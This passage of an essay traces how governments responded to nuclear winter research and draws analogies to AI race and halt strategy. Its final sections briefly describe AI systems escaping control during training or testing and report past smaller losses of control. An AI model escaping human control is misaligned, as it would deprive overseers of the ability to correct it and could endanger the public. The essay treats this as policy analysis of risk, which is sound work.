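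In March 1985 the Pentagon told Congress in a report that nuclear winter required no change in policy. It stressed the uncertainties and argued that possible climatic effects only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, which it thought should be done by continuing with deterrence and the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield. Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, called the report "mostly mush". Congress asked for a more thorough one, and in March 1986 the Pentagon came to the same conclusion. According to Malhotra and Jaworek, NATO also stopped considering funding for research on the effects of nuclear war.

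In the 1985 report, the Pentagon strongly disagreed with the argument that fear of a climatic catastrophe would deter Soviet leaders, so the United States could worry less about maintaining its own deterrent. It reasoned that it would probably never know for certain what the Soviets understood about the climate, and couldn't know in advance how this would affect them in a crisis. A government today could say the same about a rival's fear of losing control of AI.

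*Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2023) gives two main reasons why American strategy set nuclear winter aside. One is that no state could do much about it alone, because an enemy's weapons could cause a winter by themselves. This is close to Tan's argument that a catastrophe has no effect on a state's choice if it will happen anyway. The argument isn't entirely convincing for nuclear winter, because Scouras and colleagues themselves think that many possible wars lie between harmless and catastrophic for the climate, and that even limited precautions could help in those. Faulkner, in *Long-Term Consequences and Strategic Reasoning*, slides for the scientists' group British Pugwash, argues that every nuclear state can reduce the risk on its own.

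Their other reason, which they say officials rarely admit, is that a state suffers if others think it fears nuclear winter more than its enemy does. This could explain why the Pentagon said so little in public, but it doesn't explain as well why secret plans stayed the same. The Pentagon could have taken some cities off its target lists without telling anyone, which wouldn't have hurt its reputation for resolve. Yet Rueter and Kalil (1991), in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, note that it still wanted large warheads such as those on the MX missile and still planned to attack cities. Scouras and colleagues know of no nuclear state that has changed its war plans because of nuclear winter.

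So officials may have thought the risk was low, or they may have discounted it. In a government study that the Nautilus Institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, an analyst predicted that the United States would probably still try to minimise the immediate destruction of its own territory, even if a nuclear winter could later engulf the whole planet. This hints at discounting, because it would put a familiar danger ahead of an unfamiliar one that might be worse. But the analyst was guessing about future decisions. Targeting plans are also secret, and Scouras and colleagues didn't search for classified studies, so the plans may have changed without anyone outside the government knowing.

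Some of the neglect of nuclear winter was probably just slowness. In September 1985, a Pentagon-commissioned report questioned whether civil defence planning would work in a nuclear winter. A spokesman for the civil defence agency told the Los Angeles Times that the agency hadn't yet looked into the long-range implications and was still learning what it needed to know (*Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*).

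### Hawks, doves and the same evidence

Rueter and Kalil found that most people in the strategic debate used nuclear winter to support what they already believed. Hawks concluded that the United States needed modernised forces, missile defences, less environmentally damaging weapons, and more options for limited nuclear war. Doves used the same findings to argue for arms control, disarmament, or relying only on mutual assured destruction. A smaller group, which Rueter and Kalil call the "pragmatic Center", was more flexible.

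The hawks reasonably argued that if burning cities cause the cooling, smaller and more accurate warheads aimed at isolated military targets should cause less of it. But such weapons might also make leaders more willing to start a nuclear war, which could then escalate to attacks on cities.

Fear of losing control of AI can likewise support either a halt or, through Tan's saviour premium, a race.

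### When only one side is afraid

Scouras and colleagues consider what happens when neither side, both sides or only one side fears nuclear winter. They think neither side takes it seriously now. This may make war slightly more likely, and if war comes and the scientists are right about nuclear winter, billions more people could die.

If both sides fear nuclear winter, and each knows that the other does, a large nuclear war becomes less likely. Small wars probably become less likely too, because they can grow into large ones. But if each side expects the other to stop before a war becomes large enough to cause a nuclear winter, a small nuclear strike may seem safer.

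Deterrence depends on an enemy believing that a state would retaliate, and a government that fears nuclear winter may seem less likely to do so because retaliating would help starve its own people. If only one side has this fear, the other can take greater risks in a crisis and wait for it to back down. Each side therefore benefits if its enemy worries about nuclear winter and it doesn't, or at least doesn't appear to. This gives a government a reason to avoid the subject even if its own scientists are worried. Scouras and colleagues suggest in their 2024 history that the United States doesn't publicise the danger partly because doing so might make it seem too frightened to use its weapons.

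The argument that a state more afraid of nuclear winter than its rival is at a disadvantage in a crisis is sound, but there is little evidence of how much this matters. Scouras and colleagues describe the size of the disadvantage as highly uncertain. They think nuclear winter has had a negligible influence on how states manage crises, and they don't identify a crisis that a state lost because of this fear.

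### The Soviet Union and the arms cuts

Their main example of one side exploiting the other's fear is Soviet policy in the 1980s. Moscow officially accepted the nuclear winter theory at once. Soviet media used it to condemn American policy, and Soviet officials argued that even the limited nuclear war that Washington planned for would be devastating. Leon Goure, an American specialist on the Soviet Union, told Congress in 1984 that the only policy conclusion Soviet sources drew was that nuclear war had to be prevented and the United States should therefore accept all Soviet arms control proposals. He saw no public sign that the theory had influenced Soviet doctrine or civil defence.

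Scouras and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders probably didn't believe their own warnings. Soviet research borrowed heavily from American work and concentrated on the worst cases, and there is no record that the government changed its forces or strategy. The warnings also served Soviet interests, because fear of nuclear war weakened NATO's threat to use nuclear weapons first. The Soviet Union had less need for such a threat because its conventional forces were larger.

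However, unchanged policy is poor evidence of disbelief in nuclear winter. The United States didn't change its policy either, even as its own laboratories were predicting severe climate disruption. In *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), American intelligence agencies reported that they understood Soviet research and Soviet leaders' public statements fairly well, but didn't know what the leaders privately thought.

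Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, later gave nuclear winter some credit for ending the arms race. In an interview in 2000 he called it "a great stimulus" to act. Baum takes his remarks as a sign that the research had some influence on policy. Scouras and colleagues find little evidence from the time that it played a part in the Soviet arms reductions, and no definitive evidence that it had a significant effect on the reductions of either superpower.

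The reductions have simpler explanations. More accurate missiles could destroy the same targets with smaller warheads, so yields fell. Arms control and then the end of the Cold War reduced the number of weapons. If nuclear winter had been a major cause, the nuclear powers would probably have aimed for something like Sagan's threshold or stopped targeting cities. In 2022, the world still had about 13,000 warheads, at least six times the top of Sagan's range.

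Gorbachev may still have been telling the truth about his own motives. A leader who already wanted to end an expensive arms race could have seen nuclear winter as a further reason to do so, and its effect would not be visible in the numbers. But Gorbachev was speaking nine years after he left office, about a motive that reflected well on him. If his account is right, the danger helped persuade a leader who had other reasons to cooperate, which is a smaller effect than restraining one who wanted to win.

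### Keeping deterrence without the winter

Baum accepted that states wouldn't give up deterrence, and asked what forces could deter an enemy without risking a global climate catastrophe. He calls this winter-safe deterrence.

Baum proposed a worldwide limit of about 50 Hiroshima-sized weapons, far below Sagan's threshold. The limit reflects his judgment about risk as well as climate models. He chose it because nobody knows how well civilisation would cope with even a mild nuclear winter, and he thinks a small chance of permanent collapse is worth great efforts to avoid. More research might justify a higher limit.

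But most estimates of the smallest arsenal a single state needs for deterrence are between 100 and 500 weapons, so other weapons would have to fill the gap. Baum considered several tentative options, including non-contagious biological agents such as anthrax, neutron bombs that explode too high to start fires, and high-altitude nuclear explosions that destroy electronics. An international treaty bans biological weapons. Scouras and colleagues reject the whole approach because they think chemical and cyber weapons aren't frightening enough to replace nuclear retaliation, and biological weapons are largely uncontrollable and might be even more immoral.

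Baum also explains why governments can tolerate the danger. As long as deterrence prevents nuclear war, a state can keep a large arsenal without causing a nuclear winter. He thinks deterrence is likely to fail eventually, but a government that expects it to hold for the next few years has little reason to replace it.

### A scientific dispute that never ended

Scientists still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. A 2014 study of the India–Pakistan scenario predicted cooling of 1.1°C in the first year, rising to 1.6°C after five years. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, studied the same war with the same climate model and found no nuclear winter. In their simulation, much less smoke rose high enough to last. Three scientists, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, replied that the simulated fire wasn't typical of a dense Indian or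 Pakistani city. The two groups disagreed mainly about how much fuel was available and whether a firestorm would form. A 2020 Livermore study found more cooling than Los Alamos had, but the cooling didn't last as long as in the 2014 study.

Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee set out four scenarios for future research, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 nuclear explosions. It did no modelling of its own and didn't predict the outcome of any scenario. It also left out radioactive fallout, as instructed.

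The committee found uncertainty at every step from explosion to famine, and these uncertainties accumulate. Nobody knows exactly how many weapons a war would involve, what would burn in a modern city, how high the smoke would rise, or how trade and food markets would respond. The committee also criticised older studies for assuming wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, which no longer exist in such numbers. Some studies had assumed that states would use all their weapons, but the committee thought they would probably use around half. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects of nuclear war*, it advised researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases. It also recommended that American agencies support systematic comparisons between models. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, a review by Ross (2025), is subtitled "Scientists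 Are Divided".

In RAND's 1984 paper *Nuclear winter*, an analyst expected further study to confirm some of the original findings and contradict others, perhaps without settling the matter. He also expected politics to get in the way of sober thinking about policy. Two years later, GAO's *Nuclear Winter*, a report by Congress's auditors, called nuclear winter a plausible theory with numerous uncertainties.

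Although this uncertainty was a good reason to doubt any particular forecast, it did not justify planning as if the risk were zero. If a war has a 10% chance of starving two billion people, the expected toll is 200 million. Malhotra and Jaworek complain that the Pentagon treated gaps in the science as a reason to keep its policy rather than to do more research. Governments could likewise treat disagreement about the probability of losing control of AI as a reason to keep their policies.

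### How far the comparison with AI goes

A nuclear weapon causes no winter unless someone uses it, but an AI system can escape control during training or testing, before its owner has gained anything from it. This fits Hunter Ash's point that building a superintelligence and firing it are the same act, and it should make a state more reluctant to build one than it was to build bombs. A state might stop just short of the dangerous system and rely on its ability to finish quickly, but then its rival would have to believe that it had stopped.

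Governments can hope to remove the danger of nuclear weapons or AI while keeping the benefit. Nuclear states could build smaller weapons or choose other targets, and states with AI can look for better safeguards. Removing the danger may appeal more to states with AI, because a more obedient AI is also more useful, whereas sparing cities may weaken the threat a nuclear state's security depends on. But a state that trusts its safeguards has less reason to keep to a halt.

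Nuclear winter is a weak test of the offset because, in the example of a first strike, fear of retaliation was usually enough by itself to deter the attacker. If Tan is right that the loser of an AI race couldn't retaliate, a state considering breaking a halt is closer to the table's last row, where only the danger to the attacker prevents the strike. The danger of losing control could therefore have a large effect on AI policy even if nuclear winter never affected nuclear policy.

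We can't tell from history whether nuclear winter would have deterred anyone, because no state launched a nuclear attack after 1983, but none had launched one between 1945 and 1983 either. Doctrine is also an imperfect measure of restraint. A president who had never asked for a change in the war plans might still have thought of nuclear winter when deciding whether to carry them out. Doctrine is a better guide for AI, because a government that breaks a halt has to fund and run a project for months or years, so its decision is more like setting doctrine than like choosing within minutes whether to launch.

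Governments also learned of nuclear winter after they had built the weapons. When TTAPS appeared, the superpowers had spent nearly four decades building arsenals and the institutions to run them, and its findings implied that they should give up much of both. With AI, governments have learned of the danger before the system exists, so a halt would require them only to forgo building it. That may be easier, although they may have spent enormous sums getting close to it by the time a halt begins.

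Nobody can safely test a nuclear winter, so officials had to choose between competing models. With AI, smaller losses of control have already happened, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after seeing them. Governments may therefore take the danger of AI more seriously than they took nuclear winter, if the small incidents resemble the large one they fear.

The history shows that a government can keep its strategy even after its own scientists tell it about a danger to its own country. The reasons are less clear. The Pentagon may have doubted the science, discounted the risk, seen no useful step it could take alone, or worried about looking afraid.

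A nuclear state wants its enemy to believe that it would use its weapons, so visible fear weakens its threat. Under an AI halt, each state wants to know that the other will hold back, and a rival that is obviously afraid of its own system is more likely to do so. If both states prefer mutual restraint, each has a reason to show its fear. But a state planning to cheat would show the same fear, so public warnings are weaker evidence of restraint than steps a cheat would find harder to take, such as opening its laboratories to inspectors.

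The nuclear disadvantage also applies to AI if a halt depends on the threat to start building again when the other side cheats. In the earlier example of two governments with different estimates, the optimistic one kept the halt only if it thought its rival was likely enough to respond by building. If it thinks its rival is too frightened of AI to build, it can break the halt and expect to be the only one building. A frightened state would do better to threaten sanctions or sabotage, because it could carry out either without building the system it fears.
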